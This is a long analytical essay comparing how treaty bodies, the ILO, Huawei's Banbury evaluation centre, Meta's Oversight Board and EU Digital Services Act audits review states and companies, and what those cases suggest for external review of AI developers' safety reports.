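The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, has no independent committee. Every three years, each member state writes a report on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants, and the other members read it and send written questions. The members meet in Vienna for about two weeks and divide into groups, each of which includes countries with many reactors, few or none. Each country presents its report to its group and answers questions, and the group agrees on a summary of the country's good practices and remaining challenges. The International Atomic Energy Agency staffs the meeting but does not judge the reports.

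Many delegates, however, work for their countries' nuclear regulators, so they understand reactors and have often dealt with similar problems at home. They also have a strong reason to care about each other's standards, because a serious accident in one country can contaminate its neighbours and turn voters against nuclear power everywhere.

The weakness is that every reviewer represents a state that will soon be under review, so delegates who press a colleague hard can expect the same treatment. The group also seeks agreement on its findings. The convention keeps the discussions confidential, which may encourage officials to admit problems but prevents the public from finding out whether anyone asked about them.

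The convention requires countries to effectively separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. But before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted the industry. Japan had been through several rounds of review by then, but it did not create a separate regulator until 2012. Because the discussions were confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether other governments pressed Japan on this point and failed, or were too polite to insist. An independent committee with the power to criticise could at least have put the problem on the public record.

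### Choices for anyone designing a two-stage review

At the International Labour Organization (ILO), the conference committee can decline to endorse an expert observation but cannot rewrite it. This limited the damage when the committee's hearings collapsed in 2012, because the experts' criticism was already public. Under the Paris Agreement, governments' questions also do not change the experts' report. If a political body had to approve the findings before publication, any member with a veto could suppress them.

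But experts can be wrong, so the party under review needs some way to challenge them. The ILO had a suitable court but took decades to use it. AI reviewers already face a similar problem. METR can question whether Anthropic's models have crossed a threshold, but Anthropic's executives have the final say on the risk assessment. If a political stage ever followed expert review of AI developers, disputes over what a threshold meant would need an arbiter and a deadline.

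**Who selects the cases?** A minister whose country is on a short list of 24 will prepare more carefully than one whose country is among 187 under review. But anyone who must agree to the list can also block it. The ILO could reduce this risk, for example by automatically hearing the double-footnoted cases if the two groups had not agreed by a certain date. Reviewing everyone in turn, as the climate and nuclear systems do, avoids the veto but spends as much time on careful states as on careless ones. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so there would be little need to choose between companies. It would be harder to choose which claims in a long safety report to examine in public, and a developer that made this choice itself could steer the hearing towards its best evidence.

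The value of the experts' criticism probably depends most on whether they may judge a report's adequacy or only its completeness. A reviewer limited to completeness would have had to accept Anthropic's small staff survey on automated research, because the company had disclosed the survey's size, and could not have asked whether the survey was enough to support the rating.

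## Whether review changes what states do

None of these bodies can compel a government to act, and critics have long doubted that their reviews affect what happens in prisons, courts or workplaces. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton wrote in 2013 that the reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter". Creamer and Simmons call this an informal and untested consensus in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), and test it on the Convention against Torture.

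### Torture before and after review

The convention requires a first report within a year of joining and further reports at least every four years. Creamer and Simmons compiled the reporting histories of 154 member states between 1988 and 2014. Fifty-three of those states had completed at least three rounds of reporting and review.

Torture is hard to measure because governments hide it. The researchers used an index by Christopher Fariss that adjusts for changes over time in observers' standards. The index also covers related abuses such as unlawful killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention, so the main result concerns physical abuse by the state in general more than torture alone. A score of zero is the average for all countries and years, and one point is one standard deviation.

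On average, a country that had one additional review scored 0.235 points higher two years later than a comparable country that had not. A single review, taken by itself, had an estimated effect of 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the calculation, indistinguishable from it. Creamer and Simmons conclude that the benefit builds up over repeated rounds. They had expected this because the committee's recommendations become more detailed and concrete each time, and because a government that keeps reporting makes it harder for itself to go back on its commitments.

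For scale, they note that Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 between 2004 and 2005, after the Orange Revolution. Argentina's rose by 0.267 in the same period, while a new president was purging the leadership of the army and police. They call the estimated effect of a review modest, but by these comparisons it looks rather large for a few hours of discussion in Geneva. Four additional reviews would add 0.94 points if each had the average effect, while Argentina gained only 0.63 between 2004 and 2013. This is a reason to suspect that the estimate includes something besides the effect of review.

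### Would these countries have improved anyway?

Studies of whether review works face a selection problem, because the states that take part, or take part seriously, may be the ones that would have improved without it. Suppose a new justice minister wants to stop the police from beating suspects. She has her staff write an honest report, sends a good delegation to Geneva and retrains the police. Beatings become rarer, and a researcher who compares her country with one that never reported credits the review for what the minister did.

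*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by the same two researchers, found that a government is more likely to report to the Committee against Torture if its neighbours do, if it is committed to human rights and if it has capable institutions. New democracies report less often than other states, but their reports are exceptionally good. Autocracies also report, but they often whitewash their records. A country's existing record of abuse does not predict whether it reports, so the problem is not simply that only well-behaved states report. The minister's case is still possible, because her country may have had a terrible record when she took office.

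Creamer and Simmons dealt with selection in two steps. They first estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in each year, based on characteristics such as its wealth, population, political system, transparency, treaty commitments, previous abuses and previous reviews. They then gave more weight to countries that were reviewed when this was unlikely, or not reviewed when it was likely. In the simplest form of this method, a country that was reviewed despite a 10 per cent chance counts ten times, because it represents itself and nine similar countries that were not reviewed. A country that was reviewed with a 90 per cent chance counts about 1.1 times. After the weighting, whether a country was reviewed should no longer depend on any of the characteristics they measured.

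It would have been hard to isolate the effect of review with an ordinary regression, because a country's record in 2005 may be partly a result of its review in 2003 and partly a reason for it to attend another in 2007. Controlling for the 2005 record would remove some of the effect of the first review, but leaving it out could mean attributing to the second review differences that already existed before it.

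The researchers acknowledge that the weighting cannot correct for anything they did not measure, such as a minister's intentions. They calculated that the effect would stop being statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if reviewed countries had an unmeasured advantage of 0.1 points. They describe this as a bit less than a third of the effect, although it is more than two-fifths of 0.235. It is about half of what Ukraine gained in a single year, so a moderately reform-minded government could put the finding in doubt.

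They also point to the raw trends, in which countries that never reported started with better protection but fell behind those that did. This is mildly reassuring. But three reviews take years to complete, so the states with the most reviews mostly joined early and may differ in other ways. The study also covers only states that chose to join the convention.

The study gives good reason to think that repeated review has some value, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement the reviews caused. Researchers may eventually have a better test, because the UN's shortage of money has delayed reviews for reasons that had little to do with governments' intentions. They could compare the states whose reviews were delayed with similar states whose reviews went ahead.

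### How a review in Geneva could reach a prison

In *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2020) propose four ways reviews could improve states' conduct. Officials may gradually adopt the standards of the experts they talk to. They may also learn what has worked elsewhere and start to collect data they never had. Domestic groups may use the findings to press the government. Courts may rely on a committee's conclusions when they interpret the law.

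For evidence on the first two, they read the reports that states submitted up to 2014 (2011 for torture) under the treaties on civil and political rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights. They gave each report a quality score for admitting problems and naming specific measures to deal with them. They also gave each report after a state's first a responsiveness score for how well it engaged with the committee's previous criticism. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

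Responsiveness rose over time under all four treaties. Quality also rose, though less consistently in recent years for the reports on children's rights and on civil and political rights. In 1990, fewer than one in ten reports to the Human Rights Committee contained any relevant statistics, and many more did later. (An erratum to *The Proof Is in the Process* from April 2020 says that the first published graphs of these trends contained production errors, which the journal has since corrected online.)

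A government can learn to write better reports without treating prisoners any better, though a candid report is still useful to its readers. The researchers could not check whether the statistics were accurate. They acknowledge that they tested only whether the conditions for improvement are present, not whether any of the four mechanisms causes it.

The evidence on learning is mixed. Latin American governments usually send more than a dozen officials to Geneva, many of them from the ministries that would have to carry out the recommendations, so people who could act on the advice are at least present. One member of the women's rights committee suggested that Chile prosecute human traffickers under money-laundering laws, as Argentina had begun to do. In a small survey of current and former committee members, 70 per cent of 26 respondents agreed that the reports had taught them about common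 problems and good practices, but this measures learning by reviewers, not by governments. Creamer and Simmons also cite Jasper Krommendijk, who interviewed people in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland and concluded that officials there were generally unwilling to learn much from the process.

Tone may also matter. Research on persuasion suggests that respectful criticism from an expert works better than condemnation. Some committees became more confrontational in the late 1990s and early 2000s, then more technical by the early 2010s. A group of small states still complained of a "one-way dialogue" that resembled a court appearance.

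The third mechanism, domestic pressure, has the most concrete support. Between 2007 and 2014, the Committee against Torture typically received more than five alternative reports for every state report, and in all but two years local organisations submitted more of these than international organisations did. Local groups were most active where torture was regular but not systematic. They were more reluctant to submit reports under the most repressive governments, so domestic pressure is probably weakest in the countries that need it most.

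Creamer and Simmons also searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries. Coverage of the torture reviews rose sharply in the year of a review and remained somewhat higher the year after. They found few articles overall, however. From 2005 on, only eight articles in *El Universal*, a major Mexican daily, dealt specifically with the review or the committee's recommendations. If press coverage contributes to the effect, it may do so more by reaching a few politicians and campaigners than by rousing the public.

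Chile is an example of how those politicians can use a recommendation. In May 2009, the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention, as Chilean civil society groups had urged it to. By September, President Michelle Bachelet had presented a bill that cited the committee, but the lower house never passed it. Ten left-wing deputies introduced another bill in 2014, again citing the recommendations, and Chile passed a law in November 2016. To get it through, the Senate dropped an article that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for torture, although the committee had wanted both ruled out.

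That change took seven and a half years and met only part of the committee's request. Other cases were similarly slow. Argentina created a national body to prevent torture in 2012, eight years after the committee recommended one and a few months after a UN subcommittee on torture visited the country. Mexico passed a stronger law in 2017, following recommendations from 2012. In each case some legislators already wanted the reform, and the committee gave them an argument that their opponents could not easily call partisan. It is hard to tell from the debates whether they would have won without that argument.

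In 2012, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited 22 sets of treaty committees' observations when it ruled against Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation. The citations show that the judges found the committees' work useful, but they might have ruled the same way without it.

### What participants think of the two kinds of review

Creamer and Simmons studied expert committees, so their results cannot show whether diplomats would have done better or worse. Carraro compared the two in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (2019). She interviewed and surveyed people involved in the treaty committees and the Universal Periodic Review. She asked how well each process puts pressure on states, helps them learn and gives an accurate picture of their conduct.

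Her respondents saw pressure as the main strength of the periodic review, because a government has to answer to other governments in public. They thought the treaty committees were better at helping states learn and at describing a country's situation accurately. This makes sense, since an ambassador may not care what the eighteen specialists on a committee think of a detention law but will notice when a trading partner brings it up. The specialists are more helpful to the officials who have to rewrite the law.

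These opinions avoid the selection problem only because they do not measure what states did afterwards. A diplomat who felt uncomfortable in Geneva may report strong pressure even if nothing changed at home, and people who have spent years on a procedure have some reason to believe it works. The study is better evidence of how the two reviews differ than of whether either changes what states do.

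### Friends criticise less, but governments listen to them more

Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found in *The relational politics of shaming* (2018) that governments go easier on their strategic partners in the periodic review. But the state under review is more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from a state with weaker ties. A government presumably has more to lose by rebuffing a partner, and it can't dismiss the criticism as an enemy's propaganda.

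Friendly governments tend to make easier requests, and states accept easy requests more often, so a simple count of acceptances would overstate friendly governments' influence. Comparing recommendations with similar content removes much of this selection bias, but probably not all of it, because a friendly government may ask in private which recommendations would be welcome and then make only those.

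In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022), Terman and Joshua Byun examined which issues states criticize each other over. They argue that some issues are more sensitive because they threaten a government's legitimacy or hold on power. Political repression is one example, while child welfare is usually safer. They found that states tend to raise sensitive issues with their rivals and safer ones with their friends. So the critics a government is most likely to listen to are the least likely to mention the abuses it most wants to hide.

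Neither study establishes that recommendations changed what a government did, and accepting one can cost very little.

### Naming governments at the ILO

The International Labour Organization combines expert findings with public questioning, so its record is a useful comparison. *Compliance without coercion* (2021), by Faradj Koliev, Thomas Sommerer and Jonas Tallberg, found that the organisation's public reporting of labour rights violations improved respect for those rights, and that the effect lasted.

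At the ILO, the way governments are selected for public criticism could bias results in either direction. A government usually attracts criticism when its record is unusually bad, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one even without criticism, so criticism would look more effective than it is. But a government may also be in the middle of a crackdown that continues regardless, which would make criticism look useless or even harmful.

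The effect of the annual hearings is also hard to isolate because the employers and workers choose cases partly by whether a discussion is likely to help. If they judge this well, the governments on the list will improve more than others even if the hearing itself does nothing. A statistical analysis can adjust for a country's past record, but hardly for the negotiators' private judgments about a labour minister. The researchers' finding is encouraging, and it agrees with the torture study that criticism without penalties can be followed by better conduct. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from the experts' work or the political stage.

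### Is it better to be right or to be needed?

The studies appear to disagree about what makes criticism effective. Creamer and Simmons stress credibility, arguing that governments can dismiss a campaign group as hostile or biased towards the West more easily than they can a committee of recognised experts. Terman and Voeten found that the relationship between critic and target mattered even when the criticism was similar in content.

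Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Creamer and Simmons looked at abuses two years after a review. Terman and Voeten looked at whether a government accepted a recommendation, which it does within months. A state could easily accept an ally's recommendation and never act on it, or reject an expert committee's advice and pass the recommended law seven years later under a different president.

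A high acceptance rate can also mislead. Suppose a government's allies make two recommendations about torture and it accepts one, while its rivals make ten and it accepts two. The allies have a higher acceptance rate, but the rivals have obtained twice as many commitments. Since allies avoid sensitive subjects, a review that relied on them alone might produce many commitments but few about serious abuses.

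None of these studies compares what governments did over several years after receiving the same recommendation from experts and from a party the state needed. Settling the question would require that comparison. The evidence so far suggests that a partner the state needs is more likely to get a prompt answer, and that accurate, detailed criticism is more useful to people who will still be working on the problem years later. Terman and Byun's results count against relying on partners alone. Krommendijk found in interviews that even rich democracies with capable officials often ignored good advice, which is evidence that expertise alone isn't enough either.

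### Three conditions to test on companies

The statistical evidence is strongest for repeated review. The torture study found a clear effect from a history of reviews but only a doubtful one from a single review. If the same holds for AI developers, the first external review of a company's safety report should change little, and later reports should become more responsive to earlier criticism. Researchers could measure this with Creamer and Simmons's responsiveness score, by checking whether the next report answers each criticism. They should score the company's conduct separately, because a company can learn to write better reports without becoming safer.

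It is unclear, however, whether the number of reviews matters or the time they span. Three reviews of a state at four-year intervals span eight years, which is long enough for elections to be held, ministers to change and slow legislatures to act. If a company were reviewed as often as Anthropic publishes risk reports, three reviews could take about a year. Companies might improve much faster than states if states improved because they were reviewed repeatedly. But if states improved because eight years gave reformers time to succeed, three quick reviews of a company may achieve very little.

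The condition that domestic groups use the findings has to be adapted for companies, which have no voters or opposition parties. The nearest equivalents are employees, customers, investors and legislators. A researcher could record which criticisms these groups took up, for example in a staff letter, a contract negotiation or a parliamentary hearing, and see whether the company acted on those more often than on equally serious criticisms that the groups did not take up. If it acted on both kinds at the same rate, pressure from these groups was probably not the reason.

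A public record would be the easiest condition to vary, since some of a reviewer's criticisms are published in full, some are published with details redacted, and some are shared with the company only in private. If publicity helps, the company should act on published criticisms more often than on private ones that are equally serious and expensive to fix. The opposite is also possible, because engineers may respond better to a frank private conversation than to a public rebuke.

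Selection will be a bigger problem in studying companies than in studying states. Creamer and Simmons had 154 states to compare, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and those that invite reviewers may well already be the most careful. It would therefore be better to compare individual criticisms within one company than to compare companies. Before sharing the draft review, the reviewer could also ask the company to deposit a dated list of the changes it already plans to make. The review should get no credit for those changes, since they would have happened anyway.

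## How companies differ from states, with three earlier cases

The evidence on treaty review is about governments, but AI developers are companies, which makes some parts of a critic's job easier and others harder. Formal arrangements have for years allowed outsiders to criticise technology companies, including Huawei in Britain, Meta worldwide and the largest online platforms in the European Union.

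### Where companies are easier to review, and where they are harder

Nobody can force a state to attend its own review, as the United States demonstrated in Geneva. But a legislature can require a company to produce a safety report, decide who checks it and fine the company if it refuses to cooperate. This power is probably the biggest advantage of reviewing companies, although it depends on a government being willing to act against a firm that may be very important to its economy or armed forces.

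Companies can also avoid review in ways that states cannot. A developer can move its headquarters, merge with a firm that has never accepted outside review, or stop inviting reviewers. Legislators can address the first two by covering every company that serves a market, wherever it is based. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, applies to American and Chinese platforms that have users in Europe. Voluntary review has no such protection, and a new chief executive could easily end it.

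Secrets are also harder to handle with companies. Governments mostly keep them for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment, but AI developers also have secrets that competitors would pay for, such as how they train their models. Developers therefore have a good reason to restrict reviewers' access, though a dishonest one can use the same reason as a pretext.

Review by peers works tolerably well among nuclear regulators, but it would be awkward among AI developers because they are rivals. If staff from Google DeepMind reviewed OpenAI's safety report, they would learn about a competitor's plans, and OpenAI might suspect that they wanted to delay its product. Competition law is another difficulty, since rivals that exchange launch dates or agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel even if they are worried about safety. The board that oversaw Huawei's security testing in Britain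 had a mild version of this problem, because BT and Vodafone, which compete for customers, were both represented on it. Under the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), members with a commercial conflict of interest were expected to leave the discussion, and the secretariat kept commercially sensitive information from competing operators. Such rules can work for a company's customers but would be much less practical for its rivals, who would have to miss most of the discussion.

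Criticism can put pressure on a company through more people than it can on a government. A bank that uses a developer's model could refuse to renew its contract until the developer fixed a fault. An insurer could charge more or exclude a risk, investors could sell their shares, and staff could resign. Someone who suffered harm could show a court that the company had ignored a warning. But the threat of a lawsuit also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep candid admissions out of its safety reports. Customers also worry mainly about harm to themselves, so a bank will care whether a model leaks its data, but probably less whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

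Finally, there are so few leading AI developers that a small team of reviewers could cover them all without the long backlogs of the treaty committees. But the models change quickly, so the team might have to repeat its reviews often.

### Huawei and the centre in Banbury

Huawei, a Chinese company, makes equipment for phone and broadband networks, and British operators bought a lot of it. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff looked for security flaws in Huawei's products. The staff worked for Huawei, which also paid for the centre, but they needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services.

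A parliamentary committee doubted that such a centre could be independent and recommended that its staff work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A UK government review concluded that the staff should stay with Huawei, mainly so that they would keep full access to its equipment, code and design teams. The government tightened supervision instead and set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and Huawei had two more seats, one for its British communications director. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

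The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and evaluated 39 products that year. Its staff could read Huawei's source code, the version of a program that engineers write, but networks run a compiled version. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) that nobody could be sure the two matched. Huawei's build process was so untidy that the centre struggled to reproduce the finished product from the code. By the end of 2019, the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds. AI reviewers face a similar problem if the model they test differs slightly from the one customers use.

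In June 2018, the board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, and technical staff stayed for an extra day. Huawei presented its process for managing software components and some high-level evidence that it followed the process. The NCSC then chose one component, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. The search showed, as the presentation alone would not have, that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some unsupported versions with known flaws.

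The centre also compared two versions of the software for a mobile base station. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL and the later one only 6, but the later version still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. The centre found instructions in the source code that replaced a safe function with an unsafe one, so that code which looked secure was not. The board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state.

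The board had lowered its overall verdict before these discoveries. In its *2016 Annual Report*, it was satisfied that Britain was managing the risks from Huawei, but its report for 2017–18 offered only "limited assurance". The new findings gave the board no reason to raise that rating, which it kept for the next two years.

Huawei took some time to accept the criticism. In 2016 it rejected a report from the centre on how badly it managed its code and build tools. After the 2018 verdict, Capacity's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quoted the company as grateful for the feedback. That September, the board asked for a plan to repair a single product. Huawei's first plan was inadequate, and after another four weeks it still had no credible one. It then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming its engineering, which the board described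 as an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. In 2020 the board wrote that similar commitments going back to 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

Huawei did better with specific faults. Many of its products in Britain depended on an old operating system that was about to lose mainstream support. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent by the end of 2020. A further 23 per cent had reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to fix. But in 2019, while repairing a serious set of flaws, the company added a command that switched off other protections.

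In its *Annual Report 2021*, the HCSEC Oversight Board praised "sustained progress" on individual faults but found "no overall improvement" in the quality it expected. Huawei highlighted the praise in its response, which is quoted in Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*.

Access was also imperfect. Ernst & Young, the accountants who audited the centre's independence every year, found that Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested in 2020. The board accepted that the delays had not affected the centre's work. It said publicly that it was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre tested.

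The Huawei members agreed to all of this criticism, since the board adopted its reports unanimously. The board considered Huawei's claims of commercial sensitivity, but only as long as it could still report the risks. The greater weakness was that the board depended on the government to make its criticism heard. The National Security Adviser, an official who advises the prime minister, decided who received the reports. According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, no report had been published since 2021. The newspaper, citing the Telegraph, attributes the decision to shelve publication to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary.

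American sanctions led to Huawei's removal from Britain's 5G networks. According to the NCSC, the company had coped with the first sanctions in 2019 partly by designing its own replacement components, using processes that contained American technology. In 2020, new American rules cut Huawei off from that technology, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer manage the security of the company's products. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced a legal order requiring 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Years of bad findings in the annual reports had probably made ministers more willing to act, but had not led to a ban before the sanctions did.

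The board could not tell operators what to buy, but the NCSC, a government agency, could direct Huawei to repair a particular product in an emergency, and did so once in 2019.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, decides every day which posts to remove. In 2020, its Oversight Board, whose members include academics, journalists and civil society figures, began hearing appeals against some of those decisions. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that the board's rulings on whether a post should stay up are binding, but its recommendations on changing Meta's rules are not.

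The board's rulings bind Meta only because the company promised to obey them, and each one directly affects very little. A recommendation could have a much wider effect, changing what billions of users may post, but Meta can decline it as long as it answers publicly.

The board also depends on Meta for information. It can ask questions, but it has no right to search the company's systems. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to describe cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users special treatment when they broke the rules. That October, the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. It could publish this complaint without Meta's consent, but it had learned what Meta left out only because of the leak.

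Meta and the Oversight Board both count what happens to the board's recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, which Turner (2026) wrote for the company. A blog post, *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), gives the board's own total as more than 300, of which Meta had implemented 75 per cent. That 75 per cent may include recommendations that Meta only partly carried out, because the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts full and partial implementation together.

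The appendix that Meta published for the second half of 2025 is more detailed. It sorts 89 recommendations by subject and status:

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Of the Oversight Board recommendations listed in the appendix, Meta had completed half of those on transparency but only about one in seven of those on policy. This suggests that a company finds it easier to explain a rule than to change one. The appendix leaves out most of the recommendations the board has made since 2020, so these figures are not a success rate for the board as a whole.

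Some of the changes were substantial. Meta used to remove posts that called people on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". It ended this blanket ban after the board objected. The board also intervened over "marg bar Khamenei", an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei", and Instagram posts containing the phrase later rose by 29 per cent. This increase is a more useful measure than a count of accepted recommendations because it concerns what users could post, although political events in Iran could also have affected it.

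The board has much less influence over Meta's general direction. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April, when the new rules were already in force, the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and for not saying publicly what it had done to assess their effect on human rights.

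Turner calls the board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" that helps Meta with complex decisions. This praise comes from the company under review, so it may mean either that the board gives useful advice or that it rarely threatens anything Meta cares about. No regulator enforces the board's findings, so its influence depends on Meta's promises and on publicity.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

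The European Union took a more formal approach. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as handling complaints properly and assessing the risks its service poses to elections or children.

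The company must answer the auditor's questions and give it access to relevant data and premises. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends improvements, and the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out or why it will do something else. The company, rather than the auditor, publishes the findings and may remove confidential information from the public version. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of this part of the law, also includes conditions on independence, such as a ban on auditors who have provided certain other services to the company.

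The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, auditors gave adverse or qualified opinions on 18 of the 19 platforms. One failed duty is enough to make an overall opinion negative, so this figure makes the results look worse than they were. Readers have to check the individual findings to tell a platform with one minor lapse from one that failed half its duties.

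Positive findings also need careful interpretation. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points to compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. For example, the act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a timely manner. If a platform defined "timely" as within sixty days, an auditor could confirm that it met the target without asking whether sixty days was reasonable. When AI developers set their own risk thresholds, reviewers face the same choice of whether to check only that the developers met them or also to judge whether the thresholds are reasonable.

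Zornetta (2026) examined the audit reports on nineteen platforms and search engines and found that auditors also had significant trouble checking whether the companies' disclosures about their own practices were reliable. Part of the difficulty is scale, since nobody can read millions of moderation decisions. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) discusses how auditors should sample them.

A small random sample will probably miss a rare problem. Suppose a platform mishandles one complaint in 1,000. An auditor who checks 100 complaints at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and would have to check about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The most serious misuse of an AI model may well be rarer than one conversation in 1,000, in which case a clean sample would be even weaker evidence that there was none.

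By the second round, in late 2025, the audits covered 21 platforms and 2 search engines. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others. KPMG is an accounting firm with a commercial interest in such audits, but this finding is a simple count that others can check.

A company can replace an auditor it dislikes, as the social network X may have done. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and some of its adverse findings concerned duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired another firm, BDO. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets the change as a substitute for acting on FTI's recommendations. Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, such as price,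 but whatever X's reason was, other auditors will have noticed that it replaced FTI.

Unlike the auditors, the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had written in its rules for the audits that auditors have a special role in assessing compliance "early on". In X's case, however, it published its preliminary findings on those three points in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out, so the audits can hardly have prompted the case.

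### What the critics achieved

Critics had the most success when they asked for something the company could finish and an outsider could check, as when Huawei replaced old circuit boards and Meta rewrote its rule on one Arabic word. They had much less success when they asked for a better way of working, as with Huawei's engineering, or for changes to a decision that senior executives had already made, as with Meta's new rules in 2025. The clearest results of the Digital Services Act audits so far are published lists of failings and a duty to answer them. It is still uncertain whether the platforms behave better as a result.

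No government enforces the recommendations of Meta's Oversight Board, yet Meta seems to have carried out a large share of them. Huawei faced a government that could shut it out of the market, and it still had not fixed its engineering after three years of severe reports. This doesn't mean that voluntary oversight works better, because rewriting a content rule takes much less work than rebuilding the software for a national phone network, and Meta's board could raise its success rate by asking for easier changes.

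The cases show two kinds of power, access and compulsion. The Huawei centre's strength was access. It could read the code, and its government partners could search a live database, which is how they found faults missing from Huawei's own account of its processes. The European system's strength is compulsion, because a platform must have an auditor, although it can replace the one it has. Meta's board has neither, and an AI reviewer who works at a developer's invitation is in much the same position. The reviewer may get better access than the board, but cannot issue rulings that the company has promised to obey, as the board can on narrow questions.

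## Choosing and paying the reviewer

AI developers can choose their own reviewers, as platforms choose their auditors under the Digital Services Act, and most developers are also free to have no reviewer at all. There are five main ways to appoint one, from the closest to the company to the most distant:

1. The company chooses the reviewer.
2. The company proposes a reviewer, and a body inside it with some independence has to approve.
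3. The company chooses from a public register.
4. A regulator assigns a reviewer to the company.
5. A government institute carries out the review with its own staff.

Who pays the reviewer is partly separate from who chooses it. METR reviews Anthropic's reports at the company's invitation but takes no fee. A regulator could also charge companies for reviewers they did not choose.

### Reviewers the company chooses

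A company that picks its own reviewer can start a review without waiting for legislation. It knows which outsiders understand its systems, and it will probably share more information with people it trusts.

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can favour firms it expects to be mild, which can distort the results even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose ten honest firms differ in how strictly they read the same evidence, and developers hire only the five mildest. The published reviews will be too favourable on average. States under treaty monitoring have less room to choose mild reviewers, because each has only one vote among many in electing the experts who review it.

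In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would carry out its first embedded assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. An evaluator who found a serious fault could therefore make a colleague's job harder. The two companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict. However, Accenture has thousands of other clients and could survive losing Anthropic, while a small specialist might not.

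### Approval by Anthropic's trust

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic selects the external reviewers of its risk reports after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the trust gained the power to approve reviewers on 29 April 2026, together with the power to request an external review of a risk report or any part of one. A review at the trust's request can be public or private.

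Without such a request, the policy makes a review compulsory only when two conditions hold together:

- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** Anthropic must have concluded that the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
- **The public version is "significantly redacted".** It must omit so much that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the trust can each decide that this is the case.

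Williams and Freund call the first condition "a very high bar", and it is now unclear whether Anthropic has met it. The policy ties the duty to a model, but when Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it was referring to the company as a whole. Anthropic could therefore argue either that the duty now applies or that it does not.

The second condition makes some sense, because readers who can check an argument themselves need a reviewer less. But even an unredacted report would not have let them detect the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. For example, METR reviewed part of the February risk report even though Anthropic did not consider any of its models highly capable at the time.

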